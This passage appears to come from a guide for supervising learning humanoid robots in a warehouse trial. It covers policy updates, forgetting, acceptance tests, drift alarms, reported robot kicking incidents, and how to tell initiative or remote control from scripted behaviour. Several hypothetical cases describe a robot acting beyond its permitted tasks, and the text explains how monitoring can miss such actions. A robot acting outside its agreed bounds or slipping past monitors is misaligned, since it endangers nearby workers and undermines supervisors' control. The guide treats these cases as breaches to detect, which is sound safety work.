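Suppose the engineers repair the detector, the robot passes the dummy tests, and ordinary staff work beside it in aisle 4 for another 25 shifts without a breach. The maker then offers a retrained policy that helps the robot grip wet bins better. All 25 shifts are evidence about the old policy. The supervisor can count them in favour of the new one only by arguing that the change doesn't matter to the people nearby.

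Let $q$ be the share of encounters in which the new version would move differently from the old one. Even if every one of those encounters ended in a breach, the new breach rate could be no higher than

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + q$$

These shifts, like the earlier 25, count as about 384 independent encounters, which puts the upper limit on $p_{\text{old}}$ at 0.8%. If the new version moves differently in a fraction $q = 5\%$ of encounters, its upper limit is 0.8% + 5% = 5.8%, and another year of clean shifts with the old version couldn't bring that below 5%. To keep using the old evidence, the site has to show that $q$ is small or test the encounters that changed.

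### How robots learn from their own work

Physical Intelligence, a US company that develops policies for robots, describes two ways for a robot to learn from deployment, which it calls coaching and practice. In coaching, the robot works by itself while an operator watches. When the robot is about to make a mistake, the operator takes over and shows it a better movement, and engineers retrain the policy to imitate the correction. This teaches the robot to recover from situations that a skilled demonstrator would never have got into. But coaching requires an operator to keep watch, and it does little to improve finer points such as speed.

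Practice means reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns which movements to repeat from its own attempts, including the failures. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from Physical Intelligence, combines the two methods in rounds of three steps each.

1. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times, with corrections in some attempts, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. Every time step costs one point, and a failure costs a large extra penalty.
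2. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the points still to come from what the robot senses. In a run that is going well, this is roughly minus the number of steps left.
3. The training program calculates how much better each stretch of movement turned out than expected, and labels it positive if this advantage exceeds a threshold. The policy trains on everything, labels included. At work, it always receives the label "positive", so it produces the kind of movement that earned that label.

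The advantage over $N$ steps is

$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $o_t$ is what the robot senses at step $t$. If the robot seemed to need 100 more steps, and after 10 steps it needs only 80, the advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$. It has saved ten steps.

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a fixed two-armed rig that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. On varied laundry and espresso, the robot completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as before, and its failure rate fell by about half. It once made espresso for 13 hours straight. The number of boxes it assembled per hour, however, dropped after the first round and doubled only after the second.

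This evaluation measured only success and completed tasks per hour. The reward contains no term for distance to a person, so a shortcut past somebody's head would earn a positive label if it saved enough steps. Factories also want speed. City News Service reports that the Kuavo humanoids in the wheel-bearing workshop take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, and that the next goal is to match a skilled worker's 15 seconds. If the robots reach that time by moving faster, they will need more distance to stop.

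#### From single robots to fleets

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended these methods to a fleet, using 16 AgiBot G1 robots to train one policy for eight tasks, from restocking shop shelves to brewing tea. After four hours, or about 60 robot hours, the policy's average score was 0.95. On the four longest tasks it scored 0.91, compared with 0.68 for a policy trained only on demonstrations. The system sent a new policy to every robot every 50 training steps.

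*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) scaled up to 96 AgiBot G2 robots, which have two arms on a mobile base, and used no further corrections. When a robot fails, the system searches the fleet's successful runs for moments that resemble the last seconds before the failure, and trains the policy more heavily on what the successful robots did at those moments. Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had taken no part in the training. With data from only eight robots, however, training left the policy worse than when it started, by the maker's own measure, both at this task and at assembling a stool.

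Both studies measure the robots' success, and Wang and colleagues also measure cycle time. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes a system that learns within a single working session. People had to intervene less as the session went on, but according to the paper, this reflects a lighter burden on the supervisors and does not measure how well the robot works alone.

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) is unusual in measuring physical incidents. The study retrains vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn images and instructions into movements, to give up a prohibited behaviour. It then lets the edited policy take over early or midway through a task and counts events such as dropped objects. This matters because a robot that abandons a task halfway may be holding something heavy.

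A robot can become more dangerous as its skill improves. *HazardArena* (2026) tested policies on pairs of tasks that need similar movements, one harmless and one hazardous. Training on the harmless tasks alone also raised success at the hazardous ones. A robot that attempts hazardous tasks may therefore seem safe until an update makes it skilled enough to complete them.

Updates are also getting easier to make. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* presented a method that improves the most delicate parts of a task with a few hours of data. In October, Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers upload data, retrain its models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. A policy that runs on a remote server can change without altering the fingerprint of the robot's own files, so the trial agreement should require the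 provider to keep the policy version fixed and report its fingerprint with every log.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model performs as well as models retrained for particular tasks. If this holds in factories, sites will have less reason to retrain robots during a trial.

### What new training can damage

Retraining changes the same numbers $\theta$ that produce the robot's existing skills, so a policy can lose an old skill while learning a new one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

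Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured forgetting on real robot arms. Policies that each learned one task averaged 86.9 points out of 100 across five tasks. A single policy that learned the five tasks in turn averaged 31.4 afterwards. It scored 85 on the newest task, 20 on the first and 0 on the second. A site that tested only the newest task would have missed the low scores on the earlier ones.

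Forgetting can also cause a robot to break a bound on permitted tasks. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot only on picking things up. Afterwards, it reached for a green cube when told to take the purple one, and it stopped putting objects down where it was told to. In simulation, training a policy to stack blocks cut its success on ten older tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%.

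A robot's new habit sometimes replaces an old one. In *Multisensory Continual Learning* (2026), a robot began twisting every peg into its hole, which works for round pegs but not for rectangular ones. It scored 2 out of 15 on a peg task, while a robot whose training included old examples scored 10.

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training on robot data reduced a model's score on a test of image understanding from 88.87% to 0.04%. The test consists of yes-or-no questions, on which guessing would score far higher. The model had therefore probably stopped giving usable answers, so the drop doesn't show that it could no longer recognise objects.

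The usual remedy is experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. It raised the average in Zhu and colleagues' experiment to 97.2. Storing 2% of the old recordings worked nearly as well as storing 20%, but 0.2% was too little. Customers often have no access to the original training data, so Garg and colleagues recorded the old policy's own attempts and trained on those as well. This brought the ten older tasks back to 70.6%, still well short of 90.8%.

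Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is for large pretrained policies. In simulation, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found almost no forgetting with enough replay. Without replay, success on old tasks fell by 56 to 76 percentage points, but a little retraining quickly restored the lost skills. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting even when large pretrained models learned tasks one after another, provided they used reinforcement learning. That result depends on several factors together, and forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of them. Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tasks are so similar that they make forgetting look milder than it is. Quick recovery helps a workplace only a little, because the robot lacks the skill until somebody notices the loss.

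These experiments tested manipulation tasks, but a policy can also lose the skill of slowing down for a person. Random replay protects this skill poorly because it can leave out rare encounters. Only 5 of the 1,575 encounters in aisle 4 involved somebody crouching, so a random 2% sample has a 90% chance of including none of them. The site should ask the maker to keep every recording of a crouching person in the training mix.

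Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which they call monotonicity, under which no update may worsen a protected safety measure. They know of no humanoid system that enforces it. The rule has to apply to each measure separately. If a robot's pass rate in tests with crouching dummies falls from 95% to 65% while two other scores stay the same, the average of the three falls by only 10 points.

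### Three ways to run the trial

| Learning regime | Cost | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| No learning during the trial | The robot keeps making mistakes that the maker could fix | Strongest. Every encounter adds to one record, although joints still wear and people still change their habits |
| Offline learning with approved updates | Each update takes days of tests and a restricted shift | Good if updates are rare. Part of the record starts again each time |
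| Continuous learning inside fixed outer limits | Little delay for the maker, but the site needs independent sensors and limiters | Covers only the conduct that the limits can enforce |

According to Nguyen and colleagues, most humanoids still do not learn after delivery. This arrangement suits a short trial best, but some newer models remember events from earlier in a task. A robot with a fixed policy and a long memory can behave differently at noon than at eight in the morning, so the site should agree on when to clear the robot's memory.

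When a robot learns continuously, no version of its policy lasts long enough to build up a record. If the policy in aisle 4 changed every hour, each version would meet about eight people. Robots in the same fleet may also run different versions at once, as they did in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. The safety argument must then rest entirely on the outer limits, such as a light curtain, a separate speed limiter and a list of forbidden areas.

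Outer limits can hold a robot to 0.25 metres per second near people whatever it has learned, but they can't ensure that it picks the right bin. They also depend on a stop that still works with each new policy. A sensible compromise is to let the robot learn continuously behind a locked gate. The site can then save a frozen (unchanging) version and treat it as an offline update before anyone works beside it. The European rule against hazardous changes during the learning phase applies in every regime.

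### Accepting an update

The following procedure assumes that the site has kept a frozen copy of the last accepted version.

1. **Label and purpose.** The maker numbers the new version, supplies its fingerprints, and states what should change. "Grips wet bins more firmly; walking and person detection unchanged" is a claim that the site can test. "General improvements" is not.
2. **Replay of stored situations.** Engineers feed recordings from aisle 4 to both versions and compare the movements they propose. If the proposals differ by more than an agreed amount in 40 of 1,575 encounters, $q$ is about 2.5%. The store should contain every breach, near miss and failed stop, however old.
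3. **Stop and boundary tests.** The site repeats the stops in the empty cell and the approaches with the dummy, even if the update concerns only the grip. A new arm posture can shift the robot's balance or put an elbow where the stop will swing it into a shelf.
4. **Restricted first shift.** One robot runs the new version in one aisle at half speed, with trained volunteers, while the others keep the old one. Co-workers hear beforehand what has changed.
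5. **Return to the earlier version.** The supervisor names the limits in advance, such as any breach, fall or missed detection. If the robot crosses one, it stops, and staff restore the old version without waiting for the maker's consent.

Replay cannot show what would happen after the new version proposes a different action, because the images that follow were recorded after the old version moved. Engineers therefore need to restage the 40 differing encounters with a dummy, or at least in simulation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a simulator's model of the robot becomes less accurate as the robot's body wears.

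They also recommend limiting how far a single update may move the robot's behaviour, so that a harmful change stays small enough to detect and reverse. Small changes can still add up to a large one, so engineers should compare each candidate with the first accepted version as well as the latest. Amin and colleagues similarly started every training round from the original pretrained model, which helped to avoid drift.

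Before the first shift, staff should practise returning the robot to its earlier version. Restoring the policy alone may not be enough, because the update may also have changed the robot's calibration, stored skills or memory. The earlier version is a safe fallback only if the workplace is still the same as when that version's track record was established.

| Earlier evidence | When to keep it | Otherwise |
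|---|---|---|
| Ratings and response times of the light curtain, stop button and safety controller | Their hardware and settings are the same | Test them again |
| Dummy tests of the person detector | The detector is the same, and the robot still holds its cameras at the same height and angle | Repeat them, starting with crouching people |
| Stopping times and the fall zone | The stop controller, speeds, loads and postures are the same | Measure them again |
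| Clean encounters | Replay and restaged tests reveal no difference near people | Restart the count, and use the old record only as background knowledge |
| Breaches, near misses and co-workers' reports | Always, as cases for the new version to pass | |

After its policy changes, a clean record is much weaker evidence that the robot will stay within bounds, but a past breach is still a good reason to test the same situation again.

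### An alarm for gradual change

Approval tests can't catch every problem, and the robot's behavior can also drift without an update, for example when a gripper wears smooth. A rise in interventions is an early signal of such problems. Suppose the accepted version needs an intervention in 2% of its cycles, or about seven in a 360-cycle shift, and the supervisor wants to know if the rate doubles to 4%.

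A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does this with one running score. Each cycle changes the score according to how much better a rate of 4% predicts the result than a rate of 2%:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n), \qquad x_n = \begin{cases} \ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 & \text{after an intervention} \\ \ln(0.96/0.98) = -0.0206 & \text{after a clean cycle} \end{cases}$$

The score starts at zero and never goes below it, so a month of good results can't offset a bad week that follows. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 4, which takes at least six interventions.

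At a rate of 2%, the score loses 0.0063 per cycle on average and mostly stays near zero. At 4%, it gains an average of $0.04 \times 0.693 - 0.96 \times 0.0206 = 0.0079$ per cycle, which would take it to 4 in roughly 500 cycles. The actual average is nearer 410 because the score cannot fall below zero.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the real one. These are approximate averages for independent cycles.

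| Threshold | Delay after a doubling to 4% | Time between false alarms at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 cycles (0.8 shifts) | 3,300 cycles (9 shifts) |
| 4 | 410 cycles (1.1 shifts) | 10,000 cycles (28 shifts) |
| 5 | 540 cycles (1.5 shifts) | 29,000 cycles (80 shifts) |

Each extra point on the threshold adds about 125 cycles of delay and makes false alarms about a third as frequent. A threshold of 4 is reasonable if an alarm leads to an hour of video review, but 5 might be better if it closes the aisle for a day.

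Interventions are rarely independent, though. In the sample shift, the six needless stops during half an hour of low sun each required a reset, and together they would have raised the score from zero to about 3.7 although the robot hadn't changed. The supervisor should look for a shared cause before attributing a higher score to the policy, and should also check whether the staff have changed.

The alarm also needs a new baseline for each version. Physical Intelligence reports that adding data from Weave, which builds laundry-folding robots, to a model's training halved interventions per load. If an update did the same in aisle 4, the rate would fall from 2% to 1%. If the rate later doubled back to 2%, the old alarm would take about 10,000 cycles to sound, because 2% is its baseline. For the new baseline, the supervisor should subtract 0.0102 for each clean cycle and still add 0.693 for each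 intervention.

Even a well-tuned alarm can miss a rare new behaviour. Suppose an update makes the robot kneel and reach under the conveyor once in 1,000 cycles, and somebody stops it each time. The rate of interventions rises from 2% to 2.1%, and the score still falls on average. If the same update also prevents a few fumbled bins, the rate may fall even though the robot has become more dangerous. If nobody is watching when the robot reaches under the conveyor, there is no intervention to count.

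With a separate score for each type of intervention, the site can see when one type doubles even if another falls. These scores don't cover types that nobody has listed, so the site can also run the frozen version on the same camera images during the shift, without letting it move the robot, and flag every cycle in which the frozen and learning versions propose very different movements. A person should look at the flagged video the same day. The first time the robot does something not on the list of permitted tasks, the supervisor should pause it and find out why, whatever the score.

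## Telling learning and initiative from observed conduct

Suppose a robot kneels and reaches under the conveyor to retrieve a lost bin, a task that isn't on its permitted list. A picker thinks the robot has started to make its own decisions, the engineer suspects that last week's retraining changed its behavior, and the shift lead suspects that a remote operator was controlling it. The robot has gone outside its agreed bounds whoever is right, but the remedy depends on the cause.

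### The kicks in Urumqi and Saratov

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performed martial-arts moves for families at the Urumqi Botanical Garden amusement park in Xinjiang, China. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) describes footage in which the robot punches and kicks as it advances across a mat, then suddenly turns and kicks a boy of about six in the stomach. His parent later said he was all right. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that there were no clear barriers. It lists the exact cause as not established.

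Accounts of the next few seconds conflict. Sing Tao Headline reports that the robot stopped performing at once and backed away. According to Enikos's *Ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ κλώτσησε παιδί σε επίδειξη στην Κίνα*, it briefly lost its balance, took a few steps back and then carried on with its routine. The robot was probably playing a stored sequence if it carried on, but an operator may have halted it if it stopped.

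HK01's *新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地* reports that a parent of the boy kicked by the robot said the park's manager was operating it. Even if that is right, the manager may have steered every step or only pressed a button to start a stored routine. The park did little to clear this up. Someone hung up when the newspaper Dahe Daily called, and the park posted videos of the robot wearing a sign that blamed its master, the legendary martial artist Zhang Sanfeng.

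A bystander could hardly have distinguished that kick from a similar one in November 2025, when a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, knocked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth. In this case, the museum did give a cause. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) quotes it as saying that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. Yangcheng Evening News's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026) reports that local officials also blamed a misjudged distance, during a rehearsal.

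The Saratov case is less clear. On 31 August 2026, the Russian electronics shop Volga Store posted security footage of its humanoid, Syoma, according to Mint's *Russian store robot video viral*. In the footage, a customer holds out his hand, gets no response and pushes the robot lightly. It moves towards him, swinging its arms and kicking, until employees restrain it. Nobody reported an injury. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* points out that between the push and the kicks, an employee in a black shirt appears to touch the robot's back.

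ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* and Mint list several possible causes, each of which fits some of the footage.

| Explanation | What would have happened | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | A button or the push started a stored fighting routine | The fighting stance. Unitree offers combat routines for its G1 | Nobody has confirmed that Syoma is a G1 |
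| Reflex | The balance controller reacted to the push | Two-legged robots often have to step to stay upright | Regaining balance hardly requires several kicks |
| Remote control | A person chose the movements | The timing, and the employee close to the robot | Nobody has identified an operator |
| Fault | A faulty orientation sensor, for example, produced the wrong movements | The shop described a loss of control | The movements look organised |
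| Choice | The policy selected the kicks without a command or script | The kicks followed the push | So would a script, a reflex or a remote operator's response |

The scene may also have been an advertisement. The Tom's Guide reporter thinks it probably was, mainly because a woman behind the desk seems unconcerned. Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* adds that the shop often uses Syoma in its publicity, including a video series in which the robot goes on dates. Even if the scene was staged, the other explanations would still apply, since the actors would have needed a script or an operator to make the robot kick.

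Both robots seem most likely to have been running a stored routine that somebody started, but nobody has published a log that would confirm this. El Periódico's *La verdad detrás del vídeo viral de un robot que ataca* (2026) concludes that the Saratov recording can't show what caused the movements or whether the robot acted autonomously.

Incident databases are useful for finding such cases, but a supervisor shouldn't treat their labels as findings. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*, an entry in an incident monitor, includes an AI-generated passage about a shop robot that reacted aggressively to a push. The passage doesn't name Saratov. It calls the event staged but also attributes it to "malfunctioning behavior", which is inconsistent because a robot that does what its owners arranged isn't malfunctioning.

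Footage sometimes contains a useful clue. In September, a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* reports that the robot ended its movement with something like a bow, which fits a martial-arts routine better than an attack. If the robot bowed after losing contact with the remote, nobody was steering it with that device at the time.

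### What counts as learning

For a supervisor's purposes, a robot has learned something if experience has lastingly changed how it responds to the same situation. In the notation used for the policy,

$$\pi_{\theta_1}(h,g) \neq \pi_{\theta_0}(h,g)$$

where $h$ is the same sensor history, $g$ is the same instruction, and training on recorded experience turned $\theta_0$ into $\theta_1$. Here $\theta$ includes stored skills and any memory that survives a restart. If the policy picks its movements partly at random, engineers have to compare how often each version proposes a movement, because two single attempts may differ by chance.

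This excludes some changes that look like learning. Adjustments within a task don't count, because they don't change $\theta$. A worn knee can alter the robot's walk without any change in the software. An engineer who lowers the speed setting by hand changes the software, but that change doesn't come from experience. If the recordings came from another site, the fleet learned and this robot received the result.

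The definition of learning doesn't require improvement. A robot can learn to skip required steps, and it can appear to improve without learning anything if staff have moved a shelf.

### What counts as initiative

Initiative is action that the robot selected itself, without a command, script or remote operator calling for it. This definition does not depend on whether the robot is conscious or has desires. To identify initiative, the supervisor has to rule out several kinds of conduct that only look like it.

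| Lookalike | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted scripted action | The robot waves every ten minutes | Its software contains the wave and the timer |
| Random variation | The robot reaches for the wrong shelf once in 50 attempts | The reach is as common when there is no reason for it |
| Fallback routine | The robot sits down when its battery runs low | A fixed condition triggers the same response each time |
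| Remote operation | An operator clicks on a bin and the robot fetches it | The remote session log contains the click |

A scripted routine can look especially purposeful when it continues after the situation has changed. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a robot at a school sports day that tripped, fell and began throwing kung-fu kicks at the performers around it. The robot may have been continuing a routine that made sense only while it was standing. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* describes another case, in which a fallen G1 thrashed its limbs and made a man's nose bleed. A robot trying to get up could move in much the same way.

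Initiative is also narrower than autonomy. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) use three measures of autonomy from an existing taxonomy. Operational autonomy is how little a human operator does while the robot runs. Intentional autonomy is how goal-directed the robot's behaviour is, and nondeterministic autonomy is how much of its behaviour nobody specified beforehand. Their robot, an arm that helps people grasp objects, scored low on operational autonomy and high on the other two. It calculated the shortest path to a can but didn't move unless the person pushed a joystick.

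A robot could score high on all three and still show no initiative, because someone may have told it to do the job. *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) adopts a definition of autonomy from earlier work that likewise covers goals "either given to or created by the robot".

### A robot that fetches a missing part

Suppose a robot at a bench, told to "Pack the orders," packs a charger, a cable and a manual into each box. One afternoon the cable tray is empty. Without being asked, the robot walks five metres to a shelf, brings back a full tray and continues packing.

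Whether the command "Pack the orders" called for fetching the tray depends on how broadly one reads it. People would ordinarily say that a new employee who fetched the cables had shown initiative, even though the employee was only finding a way to do the job. A workable rule is that a command calls for an action only if the command or the list of permitted tasks names it. Under this rule, fetching the tray still counts as initiative at this point.

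The supervisor then checks for other explanations of the robot's behavior. The maker may have programmed it to restock whenever a tray is empty, or a remote operator may have sent it to the shelf. If the robot also wanders to the shelf when the tray is full, it may have fetched the stock by chance.

If none of these applies, the robot showed initiative, though it may have been repeating behavior from its training data, which might contain 40 recordings of people fetching a tray. The action still counts as initiative because nobody called for it that afternoon. Whether the robot learned during the trial is a separate question. If the frozen first version also fetches the tray, the robot had this ability from the first day, and only the situation of an empty tray was new.

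Whatever caused the trip, it is a breach if the robot was supposed to stay at the bench.

### Different goals can produce the same conduct

Even a record of what a robot does in every situation can't establish what it is trying to achieve. Suppose a robot can pass through an aisle fast, in 4 seconds, or slowly, in 8. If it passes a person fast, the protective stop halts it and adds 10 seconds. Its goal might be only to save time, or it might be to save time and also avoid passing people fast, with a 20-point penalty each time it does. With a penalty of one point per second under both goals, the scores are as follows.

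| Situation and action | Save time | Save time and spare people |
|---|---|---|
| Person near, fast | −14 | −34 |
| Person near, slow | −8 | −8 |
| Nobody near, fast | −4 | −4 |
| Nobody near, slow | −8 | −8 |

Under either goal, the best plan is to go slowly near people and fast elsewhere. A thousand recorded encounters would look the same.

Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the general result in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from conduct the reward that an agent pursues. A reward $R$ is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if the policy's action is always at least as good as the alternatives:

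$$Q_R(s,\pi(s)) \ge Q_R(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Here $Q_R(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Many rewards meet this condition. Doubling all the scores in the table does not change which actions are best, and a reward of zero for everything is compatible with any conduct, because then no action is better than another.

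Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that could explain the observed behavior by preferring simple ones and ones under which the observed action is much better than the next best. These conventions are sensible, but the robot's actual goal may differ from the reward they select.

Their condition also assumes that the agent pursues its goal well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat conduct as the product of a reward and a decision rule, $\pi = D(R)$, and an observer sees only the product. The robot in the aisle fits at least three such pairs:

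- It wants to save time and picks the best option.
- It wants to waste time and always picks the worst option by its own standard. Near a person, it could spend 14 seconds or 8, and it takes 8.
- It has no goal and follows a fixed rule to slow down when someone is near.

The second pair is absurd, and most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem in general, because some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the simplest explanation. An observer has to add an assumption about how the agent decides, and can't derive it from conduct alone.

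If engineers assume that the robot picks the option it predicts will be best, they can distinguish the first two goals by experiment. They can switch off the protective stop in a simulator and let the robot take this into account. Passing a person fast then scores −4 for a robot that only aims to save time, so it no longer slows down. A robot that also aims to spare people still slows down, because passing fast scores −24. The difference would matter if the stop failed or a monitor muted it.

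Changing the conditions to test what goal a robot has works only if the robot can predict consequences or retrain under the new conditions. A policy that learned to slow down may keep doing so from habit after the reason has gone, and so pass the test without having any goal that involves people. More tests help, but each covers only a change the engineers thought to make.

A robot's maker has a kind of evidence that someone observing people lacks, because engineers wrote the reward used in training. The reward for the espresso-making robot, for example, contained no term for people. When a reward omits something, there is good reason to suspect that the policy may neglect it, though training doesn't guarantee that the policy will pursue the written reward in a new situation.

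### How well people can tell

People readily see intentions in moving things. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. They asked the students to write down what happened, and only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people, chasing and fighting one another.

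People can read intent into a humanoid robot's face, posture and fists. One viewer of the Urumqi video, quoted by NDTV, wrote that the robot "knew exactly what it was doing". Ameesha S reports in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* that some viewers thought Syoma was defending itself, while others suspected remote control. Such comments are partly jokes and come from people who chose to post, so they can't show how common the belief is, but they do show that people reached opposite conclusions from the same few seconds of video.

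#### Human or AI control

Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*, using a Unitree G1 with a screen for a face. In some clips a person supplied the robot's speech, facial expressions and gestures remotely, and in others AI generated all three. The robot, its face and its voice stayed the same. Fifty people watched eight clips online, each about 5 to 40 seconds long, and rated who was in control from −10 (AI) to 10 (human).

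The average ratings for the two kinds of clip differed by 0.34 points (90% confidence interval −0.98 to 1.67). The team had decided to treat any difference smaller than 2 points as negligible, and a statistical test supported the conclusion that the difference was that small ($p = 0.021$). People mostly judged by how natural the robot seemed, its timing, and whether its speech, face and gestures matched. Stiff timing and repeated movements made them suspect AI.

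These cues could easily mislead a co-worker. A remote operator with a slow connection may move the robot stiffly, and a policy trained on human demonstrations may move it smoothly. The study is preliminary and covers only conversation, so it can't show how well a picker could tell the difference after six weeks beside a robot that carries bins. Its averages could also hide a few people who were good at it.

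#### Degrees of assistance

The people in Collier and colleagues' study had a much better view, because they were operating the robot. Twenty-four participants used a joystick to guide an arm towards a can while software adjusted its direction:

$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{user}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the person had full control of the direction, and at $\alpha = 1$ the software did. Participants made five pairs of grasps and said after each pair which grasp had involved more assistance, or whether the two were equal. The true difference in $\alpha$ within a pair ranged from 0 to 0.4.

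More people answered correctly than incorrectly at every difference except 0.1, where most thought the two grasps were equal. Participants got an average of three out of five rounds right, while guessing among the three answers would give about 1.7. Operators can therefore notice a difference of around 0.2, but not reliably. Each participant judged each difference once, so the result for each difference is based on 24 answers.

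As the assistance increased, participants also felt less in control. They could compare where the arm went with where they had pushed the joystick. A picker watching from the aisle sees only where the arm went, so would presumably find the assistance harder to detect.

#### Ratings of autonomy

Sousa Silva and colleagues developed the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with 15 statements about a robot. The statements, three for each ability, cover whether the robot can sense, plan, act, pursue goals and work without outside control. In the first test, 76 people played a game in which a distant robot collected resources for them. The robot's abilities stayed the same, but it either asked which resource to collect next, asked for approval of its own choice, or announced its choice.

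The average ratings were 4.1, 4.4 and 4.9. Most of the change was in ratings of planning, acting and working without outside control, while ratings of the robot's senses and goals hardly changed. The 15 answers agreed closely with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.928), which shows that the questionnaire is consistent, but not that a robot rated 5 is more autonomous than one rated 4.

A lower rating was partly accurate, because the participants did decide what to collect when the robot asked them. But they were rating how the robot behaved in that game, which is a poor guide to what it could do if it stopped asking. The scale needs further validation. A site can use it to find out what staff believe about the robot, but should expect the answers to change if an update makes the robot phrase its requests differently.

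### How much of an improvement is learning?

Suppose a robot needs 8 interventions per 100 cycles in its first week. Two weeks later it needs 3, and the maker credits learning. The site has kept the frozen first version and now runs it on alternate shifts, where it needs 3.5. The improvement of 5 points then divides into two parts:

$$8 - 3 = \underbrace{(8 - 3.5)}_{4.5} + \underbrace{(3.5 - 3)}_{0.5}$$

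The frozen first version has not learned anything, yet it now needs 4.5 fewer interventions per 100 cycles, so changes in the people, layout or operators must account for that part of the improvement. Perhaps staff now turn the cartons the right way round, somebody has moved an awkward trolley, or remote operators have become quicker. Only the remaining 0.5 points come from learning. If the frozen version had still needed 8 interventions, learning would have accounted for the full 5-point drop.

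This calculation relies on several assumptions.

- **The first version is really frozen.** Its fingerprints must match those from the first day. If the old policy runs with a new detector, part of the learning ends up in the wrong column.
- **The shifts are comparable.** If the frozen version always runs in the morning, it also gets the morning's staff, light and deliveries. Drawing lots for each pair of shifts is safer than strict alternation.
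- **People treat both versions alike.** Staff who know that the old version is running may watch it more closely and press the button sooner. They should know that either accepted version may be in use, but not which one.
- **Neither version affects the other's shifts.** If the new version leaves the trolleys neatly aligned, the frozen version starts its next shift with an advantage.
- **An intervention means the same thing throughout.** If staff have become used to the robot and now tolerate moves that they would have stopped in the first week, the count falls without any improvement. The ceiling cameras can reveal this, because breaches and near misses would stay as frequent as before.

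The smaller of the two differences could be due to chance. Each rate comes from five shifts of 360 cycles, and the three rates correspond to 144, 63 and 54 interventions. If the cycles are independent, the 95% interval for the 4.5-point difference runs from about 3.0 to 6.0 points, so something other than learning clearly helped. The interval for the 0.5-point difference runs from −0.7 to 1.7, so learning may have had no effect or even done slight harm. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 points would need about 20,000 cycles, or 55 shifts, with each version, and more if interventions come in clusters.

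The value of learning can also depend on who works with the robot. Suppose the frozen version needs 8 interventions with staff new to the robot, while the new version needs 5. Learning then reduces interventions by 3 with newcomers but by only 0.5 with experienced staff, who already prevent most of the failures the new version has learned to avoid. Both figures are correct, so the site should say which staff its figure refers to.

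To divide the 4.5 points further, the site can change one thing at a time, such as putting the trolley back where it was or asking staff to stop turning cartons. Either change could bring back old failures, so the site should make it with trained volunteers in the aisle. The site can also compare the minutes of remote assistance in the first and third weeks.

### Testing for initiative

A similar approach works for the robot that fetched the cables. Staff recreate the scene in a closed-off area and vary one condition at a time. The following results, for 20 runs of each kind, are invented.

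| Condition | Runs in which the robot fetched the tray |
|---|---|
| Tray empty, "Pack the orders" | 18 |
| Tray full, "Pack the orders" | 0 |
| Tray empty, "Pack only chargers and manuals" | 17 |
| Tray empty, no instruction | 0 |
| Tray empty, "Pack the orders", remote motion commands blocked | 18 |

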